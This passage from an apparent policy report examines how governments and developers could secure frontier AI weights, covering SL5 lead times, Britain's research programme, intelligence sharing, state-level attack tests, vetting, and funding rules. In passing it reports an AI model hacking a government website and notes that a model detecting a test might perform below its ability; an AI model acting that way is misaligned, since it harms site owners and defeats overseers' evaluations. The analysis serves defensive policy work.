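The formula assumes that developers know in advance when a model will reach the threshold, but a new model can pass it in one step, and the developer may learn this only after training. Moving the weights to a secure pilot site would then protect them from later theft. But the weights would already have been on ordinary machines for months, and an intruder who copied them during that time would keep the copy. Moving the model also would not remove a backdoor planted during training. A developer should therefore decide whether to use the secure site before a training run, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

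Some protections have to be in place before they are needed. Nobody can add tamper resistance to a chip already in a rack, and an investigator cannot vet hundreds of people in a week. Researchers who have never worked on an isolated network will be slow at first. A developer that could move to SL5 quickly would therefore already have the buildings, the chips and a vetted core of staff, and would hold off on applying only the most restrictive rules. This costs much more than having designs ready, but still spares researchers most of the delay that working under SL5 would cause.

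Unused protections also decay as the software around them changes. To detect this, the developer could hold regular drills in which it moves a real model into the secure environment at short notice, serves users from it for a week and lets testers attack it. The developer would learn how many days the move took, what work stopped in the meantime and which protections failed. A developer that had never completed such a drill could not credibly claim to be six months from SL5.

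Competition could also lead developers to leave working protections switched off. Nevo leaves open whether adoption would be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory. Unless developers agree on a trigger in advance or share a common baseline, each would have a reason to delay adoption.

### Britain's research programme

Britain has started on the technical part of such a programme. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced joint research by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. In January 2026 they asked companies and universities for information about threats, possible protections, costs and timescales, with replies due by the end of February. They listed eight areas the research might cover.

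| Research area | Aim |
|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Control what passes between more and less trusted networks without slowing AI work too much |
| Trusted computing | Prove that a machine is running approved hardware, software and weights |
| Digital rights management for models | Make unauthorised copies of the weights harder to produce |
| Verifiable confidential computing | Protect data in use, even from attackers who measure a chip's timing or power |
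| Advanced cryptography | Compute with sensitive data while exposing less of it |
| Monitoring of interconnects | Catch intruders as they move between chips, machines and storage |
| Observability | Collect enough information across the whole system to detect and investigate an attack |
| Adversarial machine-learning defence | Stop attackers from learning about a model or its data through its answers |

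The list overlaps with Nevo's plans for software and hardware but omits staff vetting, counterintelligence and data-centre construction. It sets no target on RAND's scale and no completion date. It is broader than RAND's scale in one respect, because the threats that prompted it include autonomous agents harming systems and security measures. The request also asked which protections developers could add to existing data centres and which they would have to build in from the start. The answer largely determines how long it will take to reach SL5.

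The government planned to use the replies to refine its priorities and design pilots in a controlled environment. It described the exercise as neither a procurement nor a funding competition. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, was among those that replied. The government does not appear to have published a summary of the replies, awarded a contract or announced a pilot under the programme.

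Other British spending has grown. In October the government promised AISI another £120 million, mainly for testing and research, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Some of that could reach the infrastructure programme, but the announcement did not mention it. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists a further £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that will use AI agents for defence, and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how Britain has tried using frontier models to defend its own networks. These efforts might make Britain safer from attacks that use AI, but they do not directly protect a developer's weights.

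Britain has no major frontier developer, so its testers depend on foreign companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* refers to reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI said that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October it was testing some of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Research on secure infrastructure depends less on such access, because a team testing whether a gateway stops weights from leaving can use any large model whose weights are public.

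### Warnings from intelligence agencies

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities by importance and separately by cost-effectiveness, which accounted for effort and how much others were already doing. Confidential computing and tamper-resistant modules made the top ten for importance but not for cost-effectiveness. Information sharing made both lists. Standards for demanding attack tests came second for cost-effectiveness, and government background checks came tenth. The rankings reflect a small group's opinions, but they support starting on information sharing, testing standards and background checks at once while the slower hardware work continues.

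Government warnings have often disappointed the companies that receive them. People interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that the information was not always relevant or usable and that too many agencies wanted to be the contact. One industry expert said that agencies send too many technical details, such as attackers' internet addresses, that companies can often find on their own, and too few assessments that would help an executive decide how much to spend. A developer deciding between SL3 and SL4 needs to know whether its models are a priority for a foreign state, and its security staff need to know how that state usually breaks into systems.

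Mitch and colleagues describe how an exchange might work. An intelligence agency learns of a campaign to trick developers' staff into revealing passwords. It writes a "tearline", a short summary that omits how it learned of the campaign, and one lead agency sends this to every developer. Each developer searches its own systems and reports back even if it finds nothing, because that helps to show which developers the attackers targeted. The lead agency removes the companies' names, combines the reports and returns them to the intelligence agency, which can then tell the affected developers more.

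Security clearances would allow fuller briefings, but people with clearances can't repeat what they learn to colleagues without them, and they need a secure room to discuss it. A tearline is less detailed but reaches the engineer who has to change a setting. Mitch and colleagues also want the government to consider ranking threats to AI developers higher on its official list of intelligence priorities, because agencies can only share intelligence they have collected.

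Mitch and colleagues disagree somewhat with Meserole about new institutions. His Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement under which its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. He argues that strengthening such channels is faster than creating new ones. Mitch and colleagues are open to a new information-sharing centre for AI developers, perhaps inside the technology industry's existing one, but only if developers clearly want it. They cite a 2019 survey of companies that use threat intelligence, in which only 17% named industry centres of this kind as their main source.

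The Forum's agreement is the obvious place to start, but it leaves out non-members such as xAI. A thief looking for the developer with the weakest security might well find it among them. The programme could send the same warnings to every covered developer, including those outside the Forum.

Meserole also wants the government to explain what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and when the government might have to disclose information that companies gave it voluntarily. Lawyers who are unsure will tend to advise against sharing. Success would be better measured by the time between an agency learning of a threat and a developer acting on it, and by the share of warnings that led to any action, than by the number of messages, since too many can bury the important ones.

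Governments can also threaten attackers with sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats, which companies can't do. The experts ranked a clear national policy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first for importance. But a government has to discover a theft and identify the thief before it can respond, so deterrence depends on the same monitoring and intelligence as the other measures here.

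### Attack tests with a state's methods

Private testers can imitate criminals well, but they lack a state's secret tools and much of its patience. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead test attacks on strategically important AI systems every three months. The testers would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's password to see how much damage an insider could do. Developers would have to fix the most serious problems quickly.

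According to Mitch and colleagues, government testers have two advantages over commercial ones. Some base their methods on classified reports about what particular states do, and government teams can also test for longer. A CISA team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months. The extra time is useful because a state that wants to steal a frontier model can wait for someone to make a mistake, which may not happen during a short test.

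Long campaigns do not fit a three-month cycle, so a programme would need both kinds of test. Long campaigns also need many skilled people. Testing each of the 12 developers in METR's comparison for eight months a year would occupy eight full-time teams. The Pentagon's testers are already in high demand and hard to retain, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. The programme could start with the three or four developers with the most capable models and use private testers for the rest.

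A government agency that uses an unpublished flaw to test a developer's security must then tell the developer how to fix it, which can make the flaw useless for spying on others. Its officials may therefore prefer to save their best methods, which would make the test easier than a real attack. Someone outside the agency should decide which methods it uses and record what it holds back.

Developers may also hesitate to let government hackers into their networks, because they have secrets and customers' data to protect and may fear that a bad result will attract regulators' attention. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders, show them each step and help them learn to detect it. This builds trust, but it does not show whether the defenders would notice a surprise attack, so secret tests should follow.

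This kind of trust has some precedent. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The testers were looking for ways around those safeguards, which is a narrower task than breaking into a company, but the developers still voluntarily accepted that outsiders would learn about their weaknesses.

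The results should be comparable across tests. Useful measures include how many days the security team took to notice the intruders, how much of a decoy weights file the intruders removed, and whether the same attack still worked three months later.

### Vetting people who can reach the weights

An ordinary employer can check references and criminal records, but it can't ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant works for a foreign government. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help.

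| Method | Who is eligible | What the developer receives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | US citizens | A cleared employee, whom the government continues to monitor | Existing backlog; excludes foreigners |
| Background investigation without a clearance | Possibly foreigners too | Findings about risks, with the decision left to the company | Needs new legal authority |
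| Check against security databases | People whose names the developer submits | Pass or fail | Errors in the records; misses people without one |

The simplest method has precedents. The lapsed federal programme for chemical plants checked people against a list of suspected terrorists and identified at least ten people with possible terrorist links who had sought access to the plants. American port workers go through similar checks. But a competent spy will probably not appear on any list, so a developer still has to limit what each employee can do and watch for unusual behaviour.

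Vetting could shut out many of the people developers most need, because AI research in the United States relies heavily on scientists born abroad. If every researcher needed a clearance, developers would lose talent, some of it to foreign rivals. The second method avoids a ban on foreigners, although investigators may struggle to check someone's background in a country that will not cooperate. Vetting people for access to particular systems, rather than for employment, would also help. A foreign researcher could then work on most projects without access to the model weights. The draft SL5 Standard would make this difficult, because its restricted zones would cover much of the research staff.

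Even an accurate check can flag more innocent people than spies when spies are rare. Suppose 2,000 people ask for access, and two of them work for a foreign service. A check that catches half of all spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag one spy and about 20 innocent people. A developer that rejected everyone flagged would treat those 20 unfairly and still miss the other spy. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, and the person flagged should be able to challenge the result. Investigators also need rules on how long they keep the files, because a foreign service could use them to find staff to blackmail.

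### Breached governments, secret tests and concentrated power

Governments are not obviously better at security than the companies they would help. CISA's testers broke into a federal agency during an eight-month exercise. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to a Straits Times article on the British budget. Neither case is strong evidence about the isolated networks where intelligence agencies keep their secrets, but a developer would be right to ask which part of the government will hold its information.

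Sharing also creates new targets. A thief who obtained a report of an attack test would know where to begin, and plans of a secure building would also help. A sensible programme would leave the model weights and detailed reports with the developer, and give agencies only what they need to compare results. The government's pilot site should undergo the same attack tests as all other sites.

The White House's 2026 talks with developers gave critics reason to worry about secrecy. In early August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finalise the scheme for reviewing models before release. Citing Axios, The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* reports that the scheme covers only closed models, not those that anyone can download. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials would not disclose who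 had seen the framework or when companies would use it. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy. It accepts that secret tests do not inspire confidence, but argues that there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. It sees the reviews mainly as a way to give the government early notice of what models can do, which might help with cyberattacks and defence and would be worth keeping private. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that the real problem was the lack of a predictable process set out in law.

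Both arguments can be right about different kinds of information. Attackers would benefit from published details of a flaw or an intelligence source, but they would gain little from learning which models a scheme covers, who decides and how often developers fail. The nuclear regulator already separates the two kinds when it reports on mock attacks. An AI programme could do the same, and let a few outside experts with security clearances read the full reports.

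A programme built to protect powerful AI systems could also give a few people control over them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much larger project than Nevo's. The United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. The project would begin with a pilot, grow if that succeeded and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that sharing control among several countries could make it more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by a single state or a technology company.

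Several companies were still paying for training in 2026, although part of his case is that it would soon cost more than almost any company could pay. Allies who share control must also trust one another, and the reported request to withhold models from British testers suggests that they might not. If every project joined, no independent developer would be left to notice if the shared project misused its models, or to offer an alternative.

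Nevo's plan carries less of this risk because developers would keep their models and sites, and the government would own only the secure facilities. But a government that owns the building where the most powerful models run could find reasons to use them. Informal reporting by CAISSI's staff to a White House office has already raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

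The programme's own technology offers a partial safeguard. The government could guard the building while the developer held the encryption keys, and working confidential computing would stop the guards from reading the weights. Neither could then copy the model without the other's help. The government could still cut off the power or keep the developer's staff out, so the law would have to specify when this is allowed and let the developer appeal to a court.

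## Who pays, and how to tie the budget to capability growth

Nevo expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Taxpayers could pay, developers could pay, or they could share the cost. The choice affects which companies take part and how much extra security the money buys. Timing also matters, because a protection that arrives 14 months late leaves models exposed for those 14 months, however large its budget.

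### The sums involved

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Half a percent of that is about $3.6 billion, which the table compares with the budgets of some existing and past programmes.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, per year | $10 million |
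| Alignment Project, a British research fund, total so far | About £27 million |
| Digital Security by Design, a British programme for safer chips, public money from 2019 to 2025 | £83.5 million |
| SEMATECH, an American chipmakers' consortium, per year around 1990 | $200 million |
| 0.5% of the four companies' planned investment in 2026 | $3.6 billion |
| Full-scale secure data centres | Tens of billions of dollars |

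With an income of $3.6 billion a year, the programme would need more than eight years to pay for a $30 billion facility. But much of that money would buy chips and electricity that developers need anyway, and they could pay rent for those. If security accounted for a third of the cost (an invented figure), the programme would have to pay $10 billion, which is less than three years' income.

The fund would also need people who can spend it well. Administration at 2% of a $3.6 billion fund would cost $72 million a year, seven times CAISSI's whole budget. The Associated Press reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

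### Five ways to raise the money

| Method | Who bears the cost | Can a company free-ride? | Does public money replace private spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Yes, if the results are open to all | Often, unless grants cover only work that companies would not do |
| Matched contributions | Taxpayers and member companies | Yes, by staying out and using published results | Partly, because members can count existing projects as their share |
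| Levy on computing or revenue | Developers, then perhaps their customers | Only if it falls outside the levy | No, but developers may cut their own security budgets |
| Higher procurement prices | Taxpayers, as customers | Yes, by waiting for others to develop the product | Little, if the government pays only for features that other buyers don't demand |
| Tax relief | Taxpayers | Not on the relief itself, since each company must spend to claim it | Largely, because it also rewards spending already planned |

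Grants suit early research that has no obvious buyer. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that defending AI infrastructure against states will probably take years of research, and that companies can fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand. Kraprayoon suggests that American agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to security and reliability.

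It also proposes a consortium in which companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. The companies would keep the commercial rights to the results, and the government could use the results for its own purposes. One developer might then control a publicly funded protection. Kraprayoon offers the alternative of a patent pool, which would let every developer license the technology through a single agreement.

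A levy spreads the cost across an industry without relying on voluntary contributions. American electricity companies fund NERC, which writes the grid's security standards, through yearly assessments. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, expects these assessments to rise from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million in 2029 and points out that electricity consumers ultimately pay them (APPA, 2026). AI developers might find it harder to pass the cost on, because their customers can switch to foreign or downloadable models. In that case, shareholders would bear more of it.

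It is hard to decide what a levy on computing should count. Anthropic rents much of its computing, so a levy on building data centres would fall first on its cloud providers, which could raise their prices. If the government also charged Anthropic for using the chips, it would collect twice on the same machines. Some of the $725 billion, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, has nothing to do with AI. A levy on revenue is simpler to collect but would raise nothing from a start-up with a valuable unreleased model and no sales.

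A large developer should be able to afford this rate easily. Half a percent of a year's computing bill covers less than two days of computing. At Anthropic's early 2026 level of computing spending, half a percent would be about $90 million a year.

Through procurement, the government can pay extra for a secure service or promise in advance to buy a product that does not exist yet. Suppose it promises to buy the first 20,000 tamper-resistant modules at $5,000 above the ordinary price. It would pay this premium, $100 million in total, only if a supplier delivers modules that pass the agreed tests. Developers could then buy the same product. Kraprayoon suggests these commitments for technologies with clear milestones, such as secure clusters for training large models. Small suppliers may still need a grant to get started, because they receive nothing until they deliver.

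The earlier invented example, in which a developer would spend $900 million on security without government help, shows the weakness of tax relief. If the government refunded 25% of all the developer's security spending, the developer would raise that spending to about $1,055 million. The refund would cost taxpayers $264 million but produce only $155 million of extra security spending, because most of it would go on the first $900 million, which the developer would have spent anyway.

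In that example, the government would have to refund 89% of the developer's spending to raise it to $2.9 billion, the best amount for everyone. That percentage equals the share of the harm that falls on outsiders. The refund would cost about $2.6 billion. Refunding 89% of only the spending above $900 million would have the same effect for $1.8 billion, but the government would need to know how much the developer had planned to spend, and the developer would have an incentive to understate it.

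### Rich developers and public money

Many taxpayers will wonder why they should pay at all, since developers own the models and keep the income from them. Nuclear companies paid for their own guards, and a subsidy for AI would make a risky product look cheaper than it is. The industry can probably afford another half a percent, given that its suppliers can raise their investment by 77% in a year.

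This is a good argument about fairness, but developers who have to pay for security still have reasons to buy too little of it. Making them pay therefore works only together with a binding baseline, which specifies what they must buy, or a levy, which takes the decision away from them. Either could close most of the gap with little public money, provided that foreign rivals did not gain too much.

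The public still has reason to fund intelligence warnings and government attack tests, because how much of either a developer gets should not depend on what it is willing to pay. Public money is also well spent on open designs and standards, because each developer would prefer that a rival paid to produce them.

For everything else, public money should cover only what developers would not buy for their own sake. In a secure data centre, developers should pay the going rate for computing, and the programme should cover only the extra cost of security.

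### Chipmakers with a common rival

Government and industry have shared such costs before. In August 1987, American chip and computer companies that were losing sales to Japan founded SEMATECH to improve the way they made chips. The Defense Department contributed $100 million a year, and the members contributed at least as much. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), the members chose the projects, and about 60% of the technical staff were on loan from them for about two years.

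These companies competed with each other but shared information about their factories and equipment. They often found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same faults. AI developers' security teams might well find the same about their defences. They could compare how they isolate a cluster without revealing what they train on it.

SEMATECH was supposed to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected it to reach parity with Japan in equipment by then, but expected Japanese factories to still make chips more cheaply. GAO also considered it unclear how much SEMATECH had helped stop American companies from losing market share. The industry was changing in other ways, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the consortium.

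SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, largely on its own factory. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, whose survival was in doubt. SEMATECH moved money to those suppliers, and by 1992 it was using only about 60% of the factory's capacity. GAO thought that studying suppliers carefully at the start would have saved time and perhaps allowed a cheaper factory. For AI, this is a reason to map the chip supply chain before designing a data centre.

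Helping suppliers did not always work. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of equipment for printing circuits on chips, but GCA closed anyway. A promise to buy any product that passed a test would have exposed the public to less of that risk than investing in one company.

SEMATECH membership cost at least $1 million a year. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers that had not joined, and most said they were too small to afford it. They had received slight benefits at most, although half thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately. The head of a research company, VLSI Research, warned that members would stop paying if outsiders got the same benefits. GAO suggested a cheaper form of membership with access to part of the work.

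Federal support for SEMATECH eventually reached about $850 million, according to the National Academies. In 1992, GAO criticised the government for joining such consortia without criteria for when to leave. GAO's *Financial Management* (1995) notes that SEMATECH did not intend to seek certain government funding after December 1996.

### What counts as a company's share

Britain's Digital Security by Design is closer to AI security in its subject. It developed chips based on CHERI, a design that restricts which parts of a computer's memory each piece of software can use. This blocks many of the memory errors that intruders exploit. The government put in £70 million from 2019 and wanted £117 million from industry. In UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), Britain's public research funder counted £238 million, but the total combines very different kinds of spending:

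| Kind of private spending | Amount | Per £1 of the initial public money |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged by companies as their share of funded projects | £4.4 million | 6p |
| Extra spending on those projects, mostly by the chip designer Arm | £102 million | £1.46 |
| Companies' own related work, by Microsoft, Google and others | £132 million | £1.89 |

The last row is the weakest evidence that public money attracted private money. Microsoft adapted CHERI for small, cheap chips, and the programme may have encouraged this, but the total doesn't separate out work Microsoft would have done anyway. The figure could also be too low, because several companies did not disclose their spending. To better estimate how much private spending it attracts, an AI programme could ask developers for their planned security budgets before announcing any matching money, then count only spending above those budgets.

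Digital Security by Design beat many of its targets. It supported 54 postgraduate degrees instead of 30, created 405 jobs instead of 100, and produced a working prototype. Yet when UKRI published the evaluation, no product on sale used the programme's technology, CHERI, so it had not prevented any attacks. The programme originally planned for Arm to include CHERI in its standard designs, so that it would spread to phones. But adapting all the phone software was too much work without demand from a large phone or software company.

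Businesses told the evaluators that they did not want to move first when few customers wanted better security. By the end, interviewees mentioned government more than any other outside influence, citing regulation, standards and policy goals. This fits the earlier argument that shared tools achieve more when a common rule gives everyone a reason to use them. Government purchases could also have supplied the missing demand, though interviewees doubted that ministers could require CHERI by name. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* describes later support, including help for a company that makes CHERI chips for small devices.

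### Members who pay and outsiders who don't

Threat monitoring has a constant free-rider problem because warnings are very easy to pass on. In the American electricity sector, a programme called CRISP places sensors at the edges of utilities' networks. The sensors send encrypted data to two national laboratories, whose experts look for attacks and return alerts without revealing which utility supplied the evidence. A year after CRISP became fully operational, it ran on $8 million, most of which came from participating utilities, according to E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*.

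Utilities that do not pay receive some of the information but are not full partners, and they risk falling behind as more of the exchange becomes automatic. This preserves the incentive to join but disadvantages the companies that probably need help most. The Pentagon avoids this problem by offering defence contractors free services. DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview* lists threat analysis and ways to reduce risks among them.

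The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat information among American state and local governments, lost most of its members after membership stopped being free. The federal government had paid for membership for more than 20 years until the Department of Homeland Security abruptly cancelled the funding in 2025. Membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Some members could not afford the fees, others had already passed their budgets for the year, and Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the price.

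A fee that small towns cannot afford would not drive frontier developers away, but they might leave for Kentucky's reason. The group lost members, but its three main data sources dipped only slightly. An AI programme would be much more fragile because it would have perhaps a dozen members, each seeing attacks that the others do not. Basic warnings should therefore be free to every covered developer, and fees should pay for extras such as installing sensors.

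AISI's Alignment Project is a current example of pooled funding, though it pays for alignment research, not security. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at over £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI. The first grants, in February 2026, went to 60 projects in eight countries. Researchers also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

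A security fund could use the same arrangement, with several companies and governments contributing and a public institute running the grants with outside advice. But contributions are voluntary. The government lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers, but not Google, Meta or xAI, which could use any published results for free. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, calls the £27 million a rounding error next to what the industry spends on development. It is also less than 1% of the larger sums that SL5 facilities would need, so a voluntary pool of this size could pay for research and perhaps prototypes, but not for building the facilities.

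### Three rules for keeping pace

A budget fixed in advance will soon look wrong, whatever its size. NERC's assessments will take seven years to roughly double, a period in which AI task horizons will double 21 times if they double every four months. Security spending does not have to grow that fast, for the reasons given in the section on lead times, but the programme needs some rule for deciding when to spend more.

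Under the simplest rule, the programme receives a fixed share of the industry's spending. At 0.5%, its income from the four companies would have grown from about $2 billion in 2025 to $3.6 billion in 2026 without a new vote. The rule is predictable, but spending is only loosely related to danger. Better algorithms can make models more capable at the same cost. And if investment fell by 30%, the programme would lose $1.1 billion a year, perhaps halfway through a building project, while the existing models remained just as attractive to thieves. A reserve fund would help cover the shortfall.

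Companies can game a fixed share by changing what they count. They could pay a smaller levy by renting chips abroad or booking AI computing under another part of the business. If the rule instead requires each developer to spend a share on its own security, a developer could relabel ordinary guards, software and data-centre costs as security spending. An auditor would have to check contracts as well as accounts.

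A capability threshold ties funding more directly to danger. For example, the programme might release $2 billion when a model first completes a difficult simulated intrusion. This avoids paying for protections that nobody needs, but the money arrives only once the danger is present. A threshold therefore works for things that are quick to buy, such as more frequent attack tests or extra monitoring staff, but works badly for chips and buildings, which take longer to obtain.

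A developer could test its model half-heartedly, or give it poor tools, to keep its score below a threshold that triggers new duties. If the threshold triggers a grant instead, the developer would try to raise the score. An independent tester with full access and no stake in the result could prevent some of this, though a model that detects a test might still perform below its ability.

The third rule sets a start date for each protection by working back from the day it is needed. If the threshold is n doublings away and each takes D months, it arrives in n × D months. A project that takes L months has to start in

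n × D − L

months. Suppose that models need a certain protection once they can handle tasks 16 times as long as today's. That is four doublings, so at four months each the threshold arrives in 16 months. If the project takes 30 months, the answer is −14, which means that it should have started 14 months ago. By the time it is finished, task horizons will have grown another 11-fold beyond the threshold.

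The next table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. It gives the number of months until the project must start, with a minus sign if that date has passed.

| Length of project | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 4 | −8 | −12 |
| 30 months | −2 | −14 | −18 |
| 36 months | −8 | −20 | −24 |

Only one of the nine combinations leaves any time to wait, so the decision to start now does not depend on knowing the exact growth rate, as long as the threshold is about four doublings away. Starting too early is also fairly cheap. If a $3 billion project were ready four months before anyone needed it, the idle money would cost about $50 million at 5% interest, and the equipment would age somewhat.

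A programme that is already 14 months late can ask developers to hold back the most dangerous models, can rely on weaker protections in the meantime, or can pay to finish sooner. Money helps more with some delays than others. The programme can pay to reserve a place in a factory's schedule before the design is final, or it can fund two competing designs. If each design had a 60% chance of working on time and they failed for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one working on time would be 84%.

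This rule depends on forecasts, which people with something to gain can distort. A contractor who wants a grant today will claim that the work takes years, and a developer that wants to delay an obligation will predict slow AI progress. Agencies could also claim to have met the start date by commissioning another study, so the rule should define the start as a signed contract for building or manufacturing.

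Past projects can help correct optimistic schedules. DARPA has supported CHERI since 2010, and 15 years later customers were still waiting for the first chips. CHERI is an extreme case because it needed new software as well as new hardware, but it suggests adding some slack to any promised date. Independent forecasters could estimate the growth rate and the length of the project separately, publish both and revise them every few months, so that people could judge from their record whose estimates to trust.

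The three rules also work together, with each used where its weakness matters least. A fixed share can supply a steady income, start dates can determine when to order items with long lead times, and capability thresholds can determine when developers must switch on the finished protections.

### Results that release more money

Payments should depend on how well defences perform, because a programme can keep to its schedule and still build things that don't work. Digital Security by Design met its targets for jobs and degrees while no customer could buy its technology. The most direct evidence of performance is whether a developer or pilot site withstands a test attack run with the resources of the relevant attacker class.

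One successful defence is weak evidence that a site is secure. A site that stops 70% of such attacks has a 70% chance of passing one test, but only a 34% chance of passing three in a row. A site that stops 95% has an 86% chance of passing all three. Requiring three passes before paying for the next stage would filter out most weak designs and delay few good ones, provided the testers try different methods each time.

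The target for detection time should depend on how long it would take to steal the model's weights. If the network lets out 100 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 20 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, so the security team has to detect and stop the theft well before then. If the team takes five days, the thief still gets a quarter of the file. A tighter limit on outgoing data gives the team more time, so the programme should assess the limit and detection time together. An average detection time would be misleading if it left out undetected intrusions, so each of these should count as lasting for the whole test.

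Developers can game these measures too. Managers might warn their staff that a test is coming, choose a friendly testing company, or guard the test system better than the real one. The programme should choose the testers and the date, and let the testers attack the systems that hold unreleased models, with a decoy file as the target. It could repeat a sample of tests with a different team. If the second team often succeeds where the first failed, the first was too gentle.

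If a developer fails a test, the programme could hold back payments for expansion and release a smaller sum for repairs, which the developer would have to match. The next payment would depend on the result of a repeat of the test attack. The programme should not cut off all the money, since the developer with the worst defences may need help most. But where developers could easily afford the repairs, a deadline would work as well as a grant.

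Public support for a particular tool should also end once the tool no longer needs it, for example when two suppliers sell it to developers at a price they willingly pay. The attack tests would still have to continue. The programme should announce the end of a subsidy at least one budget year ahead, because the local governments that lost their free threat warnings in 2025 had no time to plan for the fees.
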